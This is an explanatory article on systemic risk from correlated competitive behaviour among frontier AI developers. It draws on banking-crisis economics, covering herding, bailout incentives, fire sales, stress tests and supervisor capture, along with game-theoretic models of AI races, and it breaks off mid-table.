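# Systemic risk from correlated competitive behaviour among AI developers

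## What systemic risk means among competing AI developers

Systemic risk is the risk of damage to a whole system rather than to one member of it. Economists developed the idea mainly for banking, where a bank can look sound on its own books and still add to the risk that many banks fail at once. The idea may also apply to the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies watch one another closely, use similar methods and fear falling behind. Each has some reason to guard against its own accidents, but it is less clear that any of them has reason to guard against a danger that comes from all of them acting alike.

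A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Which companies qualify is partly a matter of judgement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a safety ranking from summer 2025 that covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. These companies compete for the same customers, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of four of them have backed some form of slowdown since September 2026.

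### One term, several meanings

Most definitions of systemic risk come from finance. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, discuss two that scholars often cite. Kaufman and Scott define it as the breakdown of an entire system rather than of its parts. Schwarcz, writing after the 2008 crisis, describes one event that sets off a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets. The official definition, in the IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), requires that some or all of the financial system be impaired enough to disrupt financial services, and that the disruption could seriously harm the wider economy.

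The official definition rests on the idea of an externality, which is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on others and that the chooser does not take into account. A bank has every incentive to balance its own risk against its own return, but little incentive to consider how its risk-taking affects the financial system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem among AI companies, which gain less from spending money to prevent harms that are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace to their source. For example, if someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim bears much of the harm.

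A developer whose model caused a disaster would bear some of the harm itself. Fudenberg and Koh assume in their model that a disaster permanently ends both competing firms' profits. Competition can also push firms in parts of the industry towards more safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one supplier of a language model and several firms that build products on it. Competition among the product firms generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it does not collect the full value of the safety it provides. Frontier developers are mostly suppliers, so Tsoy's finding about product firms gives limited reassurance about them.

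European Union law uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on the models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The Commission began enforcing the rules for such models on 2 August 2026. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers that providers must address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control over AI.

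These are grave dangers, but the Act treats them as properties of a single powerful model. Hacker and colleagues object that this contradicts decades of finance research, which focuses on how the parts of a system interact. They also point out that a model can lose its classification when newer models overtake it, even though its own risks have not changed. Their alternative scheme has a separate level for "multi-model" risks, in which several models fail in a synchronised or connected way. Five developers could each thoroughly assess their own model, and the five assessments together might still miss a flaw that all the models share.

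Grey and Segerie instead reserve "systemic" for the effects of AI's spread through society, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. They count races between developers among the "risk amplifiers" that make every other danger worse. The financial sense fits best for a question about the conduct of several companies, but it needs one adjustment. A financial crisis does its damage by interrupting a service, while the harm people fear from frontier AI would mostly come from what a model does, or what someone does with it, rather than from an interruption.

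### Why firms act alike

Behaviour is correlated when several firms make similar choices at the same time, whatever the cause. AI developers might do this because they imitate one another, race one another, respond to the same information, or depend on the same suppliers and investors. These causes can be hard to tell apart from outside the firms.

Economists use "herding" for the purest form of imitation, in which people choose what others choose because others chose it, even against their own information. By the test in Bikhchandani and Sharma's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2001), an investor herds if she would have invested on her own judgement but holds back after seeing others hold back, or the reverse. In their example, 20 of 100 investors think a project worthwhile and 80 do not. If everyone shared their views, the group would decline. But if the first few to decide are optimists,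 some of the pessimists may take those choices as a sign of better knowledge and follow, and most of the 100 may end up investing.

Investors can end up copying one another even when each acts rationally. Suppose each has a private signal about a project that is right slightly more often than a coin toss. The first investor follows her signal. The second sees her choice, and if his own signal contradicts it, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin. If both invest, the third does best to invest whatever her own signal, because the two earlier choices together outweigh it. The fourth investor therefore learns nothing new from her choice, and everybody afterwards copies too. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that such a cascade starts within the first four decisions more than 93% of the time. If each signal is right 55% of the time, the cascade is wrong 43.4% of the time, compared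 with 45% for an investor relying on her own signal, so the crowd's agreement is hardly better evidence than one member's opinion.

An AI developer could herd in this way if its managers adopted a training method because three rivals had, even though its own researchers doubted it. Managers also have a career motive for copying rivals. Asaba and Lieberman (1999), in *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, repeat the observation that companies seldom fire managers for a mistake that rivals also made, but blame them heavily for one they made alone.

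A race is a contest in which the reward for coming first is so much larger than the reward for coming second that rivals trade safety for speed. A developer in a race may match a rival's release date even while believing the rival is reckless, because it fears losing, not because it respects the rival's judgement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) contains a model that splits the pressure to race into three components: discounting (the preference for earlier over later rewards), the hazard externality (the part of the danger that falls on others), and a contest component (the pressure that comes from the rivalry itself). A company without competitors would still feel the first two. It is hard to observe how strongly real companies respond to a race, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from the premise that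 there is far more theory on the subject than direct evidence.

Firms can also act alike without paying attention to each other. When interest rates rise, many investors sell shares because they have all read the same news. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious" herding and note that it is an efficient response. In AI, a published finding that larger models perform better could lead every developer to buy more chips. Public rankings of models may have a similar effect because they give developers the same target. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers competing on a shared evaluation. They end up making similar investments if a given investment yields about the same capabilities at each company and if small differences between companies do not set off large reactions.

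Common suppliers and investors make AI developers behave alike more by constraining them than by influencing their beliefs. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a country whose citizens can buy only domestic shares and bonds, while foreigners can also invest abroad. After bad news from abroad, the foreigners buy domestic investments from the citizens. Each group appears to move as a herd, although its members decide independently. Similarly, AI developers that buy chips from one manufacturer would all slow down in a shortage, and those that share an investor may all face the same demand for faster growth.

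The right remedy depends on why developers behave alike. More openness about private doubts would weaken a cascade, but it would do little to change the behaviour of a developer that already knows the danger and fears losing. Agreements or laws that change the rewards address a race, and a wider choice of suppliers addresses dependence on the same ones. If developers are responding efficiently to good public information, there may be nothing to remedy.

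Bikhchandani and Sharma think it may be impossible to tell the causes apart with the usual data on trades and prices. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) similarly criticised earlier studies for treating clusters of similar trades as herding without ruling out a common reaction to public announcements. One approach is to look at whom firms follow. Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, divide theories of imitation into those in which firms follow others who seem better informed and those in which they copy rivals to keep level or to soften competition. Their earlier study applied this distinction to Japanese soft drinks, a market in which 28 firms brought out a honey drink in 1989 alone. Firms tended to introduce brand-new products after larger competitors had done so, which suggests that they were learning from them. In established categories,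 they tended to copy firms with similar resources, which suggests rivalry. A comparable test on AI developers would cover far fewer firms, so its results would be weak.

### Each firm's risk and the risk of failing together

Similar behaviour among competing developers can change the risk in two ways. The level effect is the rise that competition causes in each firm's own chance of a serious failure. The coincidence effect is the rise in the chance that several firms fail together, with each firm's own chance unchanged.

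Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance per year of a serious failure, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, and the chance that all five developers fail that year is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, either all five developers fail or none does, so both chances are 2%.

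| Each developer's yearly chance of failure | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, independent | 9.6% | about 3 in a billion |
| 2%, about half of it from a shared cause | 5.9% | 1% |
| 2%, perfectly correlated | 2% | 2% |
| 4%, independent | 18.5% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 4%, perfectly correlated | 4% | 4% |

In the first three rows the average number of failures is the same, one every ten years. Correlation only changes whether they happen separately or together. Correlation is dangerous when harm results only from joint failure. If hospitals and power companies could switch from a faulty model to a competitor's, one failure would be a nuisance, but five at once might be a disaster. The IMF, BIS and FSB recognise such cases in banking, warning that institutions too small to matter individually can matter collectively if they fall into distress at the same time. The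 second row suggests that even partial correlation can be a problem. When a shared cause accounts for half of the risk, joint failure goes from practically impossible to once in a hundred years.

When a single failure is enough for catastrophe, correlation lowers the probability of catastrophe from 9.6% to 2%. An escaped pathogen, for example, would not be much less deadly because four other companies had been careful. The banking analogy therefore only partly applies, since variety among developers would in this case create more separate chances of disaster. However, this calculation does not account for the possibility that a first failure short of catastrophe might warn the other four developers in time, a warning they would not get if all five failed at once.

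Racing is harmful in both cases because it raises each developer's 2% chance of failure. If failures were independent and competition doubled that chance to 4%, the chance of at least one failure would nearly double and the chance of five would grow 32-fold. Racing may also make failures coincide, for instance if every developer shortens the same safety test in the same month. Imitation can lower each developer's risk, if they copy a good safeguard, or raise it, if they copy a careless shortcut, but either way it makes them more alike.

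### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual starting point for explaining why companies that understand this risk keep racing. In it, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both serve longer than if both had stayed silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story.

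Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both are fast, each earns 1. If only one is fast, it earns 4 and the careful one earns nothing. Each developer therefore earns more by being fast, whatever the other does. Both choose speed and earn 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had been careful. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice, and a developer that slowed down alone would earn nothing.

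These payoffs do not include the risk of disaster. Suppose that each decision to be fast creates a danger with an expected loss of 0.5 to each developer. Being fast still gives a developer the higher payoff, whatever its rival does. Once that loss exceeds 1, being careful gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does, and the dilemma disappears. Because each developer counts only its own losses, both would still choose to be fast if the expected loss to the public were 100 and the loss to each developer stayed at 0.5. The game also has only one round, whereas real developers compete repeatedly. A company that expects its rival to respond to speed with speed next year has a reason for restraint that the prisoners lack.

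## How banks come to fail together

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by being fast whatever its rival does. For banks, by contrast, a risk often becomes more attractive as more of the other banks take it. Economists have found several reasons for this, including managers' concern for their careers and the expectation of a government rescue. Banks can also become alike through ordinary prudence, because banks that each spread their risks may end up holding the same assets.

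### Being wrong in company

Concern for their careers can lead managers to copy others and ignore good private information. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models two managers who decide in turn whether to invest. Able managers receive useful signals about the investment and the others receive only noise, but neither the managers nor their future employers know who is able. Employers judge a manager both by whether the decision turned out well and by whether it matched the other manager's. Agreement counts in a manager's favour because able managers respond to the same evidence, while the others err at random.

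A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive to conform can be. Suppose half of all managers are able and receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, while the rest receive independent signals that are right half the time. If employers assume that each manager follows her own signal, they will judge a manager 13% likely to be able if she alone was wrong, but 46% likely if her colleague made the same mistake. Agreement also helps her reputation when she is right, since the probability is 65% if both managers were right and 53% if only she was. A second manager whose signal contradicts the first manager's choice therefore does better to ignore her signal and make the same choice, which prevents anyone else from learning what she knew.

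Scharfstein and Stein believed that their result depended on able managers having correlated signals. In a published comment, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that herding arises in the model without this assumption, except in degenerate cases. Intuitively, a manager who wants to look well informed tries to back the option most likely to prove right, and the first manager's decision is evidence about which option that is. Their correction makes the mechanism more general, but also harder to distinguish from the information cascades that Bikhchandani and Sharma describe.

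Some evidence suggests that career concerns affect real investors. *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1999) found that funds were quicker to dismiss young managers than older ones for poor performance, and that young managers held more conventional portfolios. The other mechanisms depend more on how banks fail and who pays when they do.

### Too many to fail

Banks are limited-liability companies, so their owners can lose no more than they have invested. Acharya (2009) showed in *A theory of systemic risk and design of prudential bank regulation* that this can lead banks to choose correlated investments when one bank's failure hurts the others. For example, a bank that survives its rival's failure may have to pay more to borrow. Its owners would rather the two banks succeed or fail together, because most of the extra damage from a joint failure falls on other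 people.

The prospect of a rescue strengthens this incentive. In a hypothetical example, two banks each choose one of two independent assets, each of which has a 10% chance of failing. A bank that fails alone loses 100. If both banks fail, the state rescues both, and taxpayers cover the loss of 100 for each bank.

If the banks choose different assets, each has a 9% chance (10% × 90%) of failing alone, so its expected loss is 9. If they choose the same asset, neither can fail alone, so the expected loss is zero.

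| | Different assets | Same asset |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that both banks fail | 1% | 10% |
| Each bank's expected loss | 9 | 0 |
| Taxpayers' expected cost | 2 | 20 |

Neither bank has become more likely to fail, so the effect comes entirely from their failures coinciding more often. The banks together save 18, and taxpayers pay 18 more. Society also bears any extra disruption from a joint failure, which is now ten times as likely. Even if the state rescues the banks only half the time, each bank still saves 4.5 by choosing the same asset as the other.

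However, the example leaves out a reason for banks to differ. In Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, a bank that survives alone can buy its failed rival cheaply. Outside investors cannot run a bank's loans as well as another bank can, so they offer less for them, and the survivor needs only to match their offer. Acharya and Yorulmazer calculate that a bank's expected gain from choosing the same industry as its rival is

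α(1 − α)(B − D)

where α is the chance that an investment succeeds, B is what the rescue is worth to the bank's owners, and D is the discount at which a lone survivor buys its rival. Banks choose the same industry when B is larger than D. In the example above, α is 0.9 and B is 100, which gives a gain of 9 when there is no discount. If a lone survivor could make more than 100 from buying the failed bank, the two banks would choose different assets.

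The state could remove the incentive by promising never to rescue a bank, but the promise is hard to believe. When one bank fails, selling it to the survivor is the cheapest solution. When both fail, only outsiders are left to buy, and a rescue may cost society less than a sale to people who will manage the loans badly. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the authorities would like to commit to it in advance but have reason to abandon it once both banks have failed. The state could also reduce B by taking a large share of any bank it rescues. But owners left with too small a stake may run the bank for their own benefit, which limits how much the state can take.

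Acharya and Yorulmazer also find that small banks have a stronger motive to herd than large ones. The authorities will rescue a very large bank even if no other bank fails, and if a small rival fails while the large bank survives, the large bank can buy it. A small bank cannot afford to buy a large one, and it may be rescued only if the large one fails too. The small bank therefore wants to copy the large bank, which wants to be different. As evidence, Acharya and Yorulmazer cite Jain and Gupta's study of US lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84, in which regional banks followed the decisions of 24 large banks. This fits the theory, but the regional banks might have followed because they assumed that the large banks knew more about foreign borrowers.

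### Collective moral hazard

In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, the regulator rescues particular banks. In a crisis, central banks also use tools that help everyone at once, such as a cut in interest rates. Farhi and Tirole (2012) showed in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* that such tools give banks a reason to take the same risks at the same time. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss, and it becomes collective when help comes only if many banks fail together.

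The banks in the model make long-term investments and may need fresh money halfway through. Each bank decides in advance how much cash to keep in case it does. A bank that keeps little can invest more, but it must shrink in a crisis unless borrowing is cheap. The central bank can lower interest rates to make borrowing cheap, but this distorts the whole economy, for example by helping worthless projects elsewhere get funding. Part of this harm is the same however many banks need help.

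Because that cost is fixed, the central bank cuts rates only when enough banks are in trouble. If a rate cut costs the economy 50 and saving each bank is worth 10, the central bank will not act for three troubled banks but will act for six. A bank that gambles while its rivals are careful will therefore get no help, while one that keeps plenty of cash when its rivals keep none gives up growth to protect itself against a crisis in which the central bank would have saved it anyway. Farhi and Tirole cite Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, who said in the summer of 2007 that while the music is playing "you have to get up and dance".

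Under some conditions the model has two equilibria. In one, banks expect the central bank to be tough, so they keep enough cash and need no rescue. In the other, they expect it to be soft, so they keep no cash, and the central bank has little choice but to rescue them. The public is better off in the first equilibrium and the banks' owners in the second. When Farhi and Tirole also let banks choose when to be at risk, the banks concentrate all their risk in the same circumstances. Standard finance theory predicts the opposite, because investors normally value a business that does well when others do badly.

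Their remedy is a rule requiring banks to hold enough cash, or equivalently a limit on short-term debt. If every bank could survive a crisis at normal interest rates, the central bank would have no reason to cut rates. Breaking large banks into small ones would not help in the basic model, because a hundred small banks that ran short of cash together would leave the central bank with the same choice. It could help if a large bank's failure did more damage relative to its size than a small one's, or drew more pressure for a rescue.

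In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, a bank that survives when others fail can profit by buying them, which restrains herding. Farhi and Tirole remove this reward by assuming that a bank's managers are indispensable, so healthy banks have no advantage in taking over failed ones. How strongly real banks herd in expectation of a rescue therefore depends partly on whether healthy banks can profitably buy failed ones.

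### Diversification that makes banks alike

Even banks that expect no help can become more alike by diversifying, or spreading their money over many assets. Financial advisers usually recommend this because gains on some assets often offset losses on others. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that diversification can make each bank safer while making a joint failure more likely.

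In *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020) restate the model with explicit formulas. Two banks each begin with one asset. The assets' values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and s. A bank fails if its holdings are worth less than d. Without diversification, each bank fails with probability d/s, and both fail with probability d²/s². If each bank swaps half of its asset for half of the other's, the two hold identical portfolios, and the probability that both fail rises to 2d²/s².

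If d is a tenth of s, each bank has a 10% chance of failing before any swap, and the chance that both fail is 1%. After a full swap, each bank's chance of failing drops to 2%, but the two always fail together, so the chance of joint failure rises to 2%. The chance that at least one fails drops from 19% to 2%. Keeping the banks separate is better here only if a joint failure does more than 18 times the damage of a single one.

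A partial swap can be better than a full swap or none. If each bank exchanges only a quarter of its asset, its own chance of failure falls to about 2.7%, which is most of the reduction a full swap would give, and the chance of joint failure rises only to about 1.3%. The partial swap is better than the full one if a joint failure does more than four times the damage of a single failure. Wagner concludes more generally that the best degree of diversification may be arbitrarily low if systemic crises do enough damage.

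Each bank will still tend to diversify too much. Wagner (2009), in *Efficient Asset Allocations in the Banking Sector and Financial Regulation*, points out that a bank's choice of assets determines whether it will be in trouble when other banks are weak too. A failure then does more harm to the other banks, and that extra harm is an externality.

Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's calculation but dispute the policy lesson. Banks and regulators commonly measure risk by value at risk, the loss that a portfolio has only a small chance, such as 1%, of exceeding. They show that diversification generally lowers this figure at high confidence levels, both for each of two banks and for the two combined. A regulator using it would therefore encourage diversification. But the combined figure assumes that one bank's gains can cover the other's losses, which is usually false unless the banks have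 merged. Their argument is better evidence that a popular measure can hide Wagner's problem than that the problem is unimportant.

The result extends beyond two banks. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, simulated systems of several banks and several assets in which the social cost rose more than proportionally with the number of failures. Each bank did best by spreading its money evenly over all the assets, but it was often best for society if each bank held a different mixture of assets.

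### Fire sales

In the models described so far, banks lose money together because their assets lose value together. Banks can also cause the losses themselves by selling assets at the same time. A fire sale is a forced sale at less than the asset's normal price.

Forced sales can be large because banks borrow most of what they invest. If a bank has assets of 100, funded by 90 of debt and 10 of its owners' money, a 2% fall in prices leaves it with assets of 98 and only 8 of its owners' money. To bring its assets back to ten times its owners' money, it must sell 18 of them, leaving 80. If each 100 of sales lowers the price by 1%, this bank's sales alone would lower it by only 0.18%. Ten such banks holding the same asset would sell 180 and lower the price by another 1.8%, almost as much as the original fall, and this would force a second round of sales.

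*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) calls risk of this kind endogenous because it comes from the behaviour of people within the market. Traders who expect trouble cut their holdings, and their selling produces the price swings they feared. The paper models the resulting level of risk as a fixed point, where the risk traders perceive equals the risk their reactions create. Prices from a calm period, when few people have to sell, may therefore contain little information about what will happen when everyone has to.

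Fire sales also mean that the coincidence effect and the level effect are not always separate. A bank that holds the same assets as other banks is more likely to fail at the same time as they do, but it can also lose money when they sell those assets, which raises its own chance of failure.

### The hedge fund losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered the worst losses in their history. They bought shares that their models favoured and bet against others, so that market-wide movements would roughly cancel out. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) investigated why so many of these funds lost money in the same few days.

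Khandani and Lo could not see what the funds held, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day, the simulation bought US shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better, sizing each position in proportion to the share's difference from the average. Before trading costs, the strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo attributed part of the decline to more money being invested in the same opportunities. To match the strategy's 1998 return in 2007, a fund would have needed more than four times as much leverage, meaning positions more than four times as large for the same amount of its investors' money.

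The simulated strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday. On Friday it gained 5.92%, recovering most of the loss. With leverage of 8 to 1, which Khandani and Lo considered realistic for 2007, it would have lost about 4.6%, 11.3% and 11.4%, then gained 23.7%. A fund that cut its positions on Thursday to limit its losses would have missed most of the recovery.

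Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had quickly closed out a portfolio of this kind, probably to raise cash or reduce risk after losses in some other market. This lowered the price of shares that similar funds owned and raised the price of shares they had bet against. Those funds then reached their own loss limits and began to close the same positions. Friday's rebound supports this account, because prices that had fallen on bad news about the companies would probably not have recovered so quickly.

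In a second study, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007? Evidence from Factors and Transactions Data*, Khandani and Lo simulated portfolios based on five common ways of valuing shares and examined individual trades. They found signs that funds had been unwinding such portfolios since July, with a burst of selling that lasted about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August. They also inferred that some market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell throughout the day, withdrew from the market starting on 8 August, leaving fewer buyers for the funds' shares.

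The evidence is indirect, because Khandani and Lo did not identify the first seller, and they presented their explanation as a hypothesis. But the sharp loss and quick recovery are hard to explain unless many funds held similar positions. The funds also had little reason to expect a government rescue, so similar methods and heavy borrowing seem to have been enough to cause losses at many of them at once.

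### Tools for the whole system

Before the 2008 crisis, regulators concentrated on the safety of individual banks. Acharya's model implies that rules based only on a bank's own risk can make systemic risk worse, and he proposed also regulating each bank on its joint risk with other banks. Danielsson raised a related objection to Basel II, an international agreement that tied the capital a bank must hold (the owners' money available to absorb losses) to the measured risk of its assets. When measured risk rises everywhere, such rules can push every bank to sell assets at the same time.

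Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the financial system as a whole stable, rather than each individual bank. Its best-known tool is a capital surcharge for banks whose failure would do the most damage. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, scores the largest banks on their size, complexity, cross-border activity, links to other institutions and how hard their services would be to replace. Banks with high scores must hold extra capital equal to 1–3.5% of their risk-weighted assets.

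Surcharges have a mixed record. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, concluded in its 2021 evaluation of the "too big to fail" reforms that large banks had become better able to absorb losses, although obstacles to closing them safely remained. But banks can lower the scores that determine their surcharges without becoming much safer. *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, by Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, found that European banks reduced some activities at the end of the year, when regulators calculate the scores. In March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged the emergency sale of Credit Suisse to UBS even though Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements, including the surcharge.

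The surcharge also does little to discourage banks from becoming alike. A bank's score depends on how much damage its own failure would do, so the score doesn't change if other banks hold the same assets. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, Goodhart and Wagner (2012) criticised Basel III, the agreement that followed the crisis, for ignoring how alike the largest banks had become.

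Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, measure a bank's contribution to systemic risk by how much the whole financial system's value at risk changes when that bank goes from its usual condition to distress. Suppose the system's worst loss in a hundred weeks is 3% when the bank is in its usual condition and 8% when it is in distress. The bank's measured contribution is then 5 percentage points. Adrian and Brunnermeier estimate these contributions from market prices and banks' accounts. They find that a bank's own value at risk is a poor guide to its contribution, which supports measuring the two separately.

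CoVaR includes both the harm a bank does to others and the risks it shares with them, so it is useful for detecting correlated behaviour but a weak basis for blaming any one bank. At the end of 2006, a forward-looking version would have predicted more than a third of the contributions to systemic risk that Adrian and Brunnermeier later measured in the crisis. Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures*, found that the leading measures of systemic risk identified different banks as the most dangerous, and that simpler quantities such as a bank's total debts explained much of the rankings.

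Stress tests don't rely on past prices alone. Regulators describe a severe recession or market fall and estimate what each bank would lose. In spring 2009, US regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and projected losses of about $600 billion over two years. They told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. Many economists think publishing the results helped restore confidence, partly because the government had promised capital to any company that could not raise it privately.

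European regulators were less successful. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks and failed only seven, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by the end of November the country needed an international rescue, mainly because of its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the next test in July 2011 and had to be broken up that October. In designing the scenarios, regulators had given too little weight to a government default, even though investors feared this most.

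Stress tests can themselves make banks more similar, which should worry regulators. If every bank must survive the same hypothetical recession, they all have reason to buy the assets that would do well in it. *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2019) found that the portfolios of large US banks became more alike after regular testing began, and that banks that did poorly on the tests moved towards the holdings of banks that did well.

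### Supervisors inside the bank

Regulators can also place their own staff inside a bank. In the United States, teams from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, work year-round at the largest banks. They can read internal documents, attend meetings and question managers, so they may notice problems that do not appear in published accounts.

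Banks seem to take less risk when supervisors give them more attention or work nearby. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of supervisors' time, with banks of similar size in districts with bigger competitors. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and had steadier earnings, without growing more slowly. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) studies the OCC's closure of local offices. Banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. Neither study isolates the effect of having supervisors work inside the bank.

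Proximity to the firms they oversee can also lead supervisors to serve those firms' interests, a problem known as capture. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had not done more before the crisis. Beim interviewed about two dozen people and described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks, sought consensus and hesitated to speak up. One employee said they saw capture set in within three weeks of starting work. Beim recommended hiring people willing to challenge both the banks and their own superiors.

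The New York Fed hired one such person, the lawyer Carmen Segarra, in 2011 and placed her at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra later said that her superiors had pressed her to soften this finding, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and journalists published parts of them in 2014. In some of the conversations, supervisors discuss how to raise concerns without upsetting the bank. The New York Fed denied that it dismissed her because of her findings. A court dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on whether she had been right about Goldman.

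Beim's interviews and Segarra's recordings are strong evidence that capture can happen, but they come from one institution, so they cannot show how common it is. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014), a larger study, compared state and federal supervisors who took turns examining the same US banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often. State supervisors gave more weight to local economic conditions and sometimes had fewer resources, but the study found no evidence that they were lenient in the hope of a job at a bank.

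Regulators have tried to limit capture by moving staff between banks every few years. A 2004 US law also bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave their agency, from working for a bank they recently oversaw. Rotation loses the departing supervisor's knowledge of the bank, which a successor may need months to rebuild.

Even supervisors who see a problem may not act on it in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that the supervisors had found many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. After the collapse, the government guaranteed all of the bank's deposits, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared that other banks would fail too.

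## Models of how competition changes spending on safety

The banking models explain why firms choose the same risks. Economic models of AI races mostly address the level effect, which is how much safety each developer gives up to get ahead of the others.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each starts with a 50% chance of winning. A developer that skips some safety tests finishes sooner, which raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points and lowers its rival's by the same amount. Skipping the tests also adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which society would lose 1,000 and each developer would lose 20.

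Skipping the tests gains a developer 20 (20% of 100) and loses it 0.6 (3% of 20), so each developer skips them whatever its rival does. Their chances of winning are then even again, so neither gains anything, but the chance of disaster is 6 points higher. That is an expected loss of 1.2 for each developer and 60 for society.

The developers would keep the tests only if each stood to lose more than 667 in a disaster, over six times the value of the prize. Better knowledge of the danger might not change their choice either. If they learned that each decision to skip the tests added 30 percentage points to the risk of disaster instead of 3, the expected loss to the developer skipping them would still be only 6.

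The example assumes that a shortcut raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. In the models that follow, the gain depends on factors such as the number of rivals, what they know about one another and how much a small lead matters.

### Skill, safety and knowledge of rivals

Much of this literature builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

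A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, abandoning all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, which depends mostly on skill, so doing so seldom changes who wins. If μ is close to 0, precautions decide the race, and the teams take none.

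In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win. However, the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

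s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this formula gives more than 1. Adding teams lowers s because each team wins less often, so it less often suffers from its own carelessness.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
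|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
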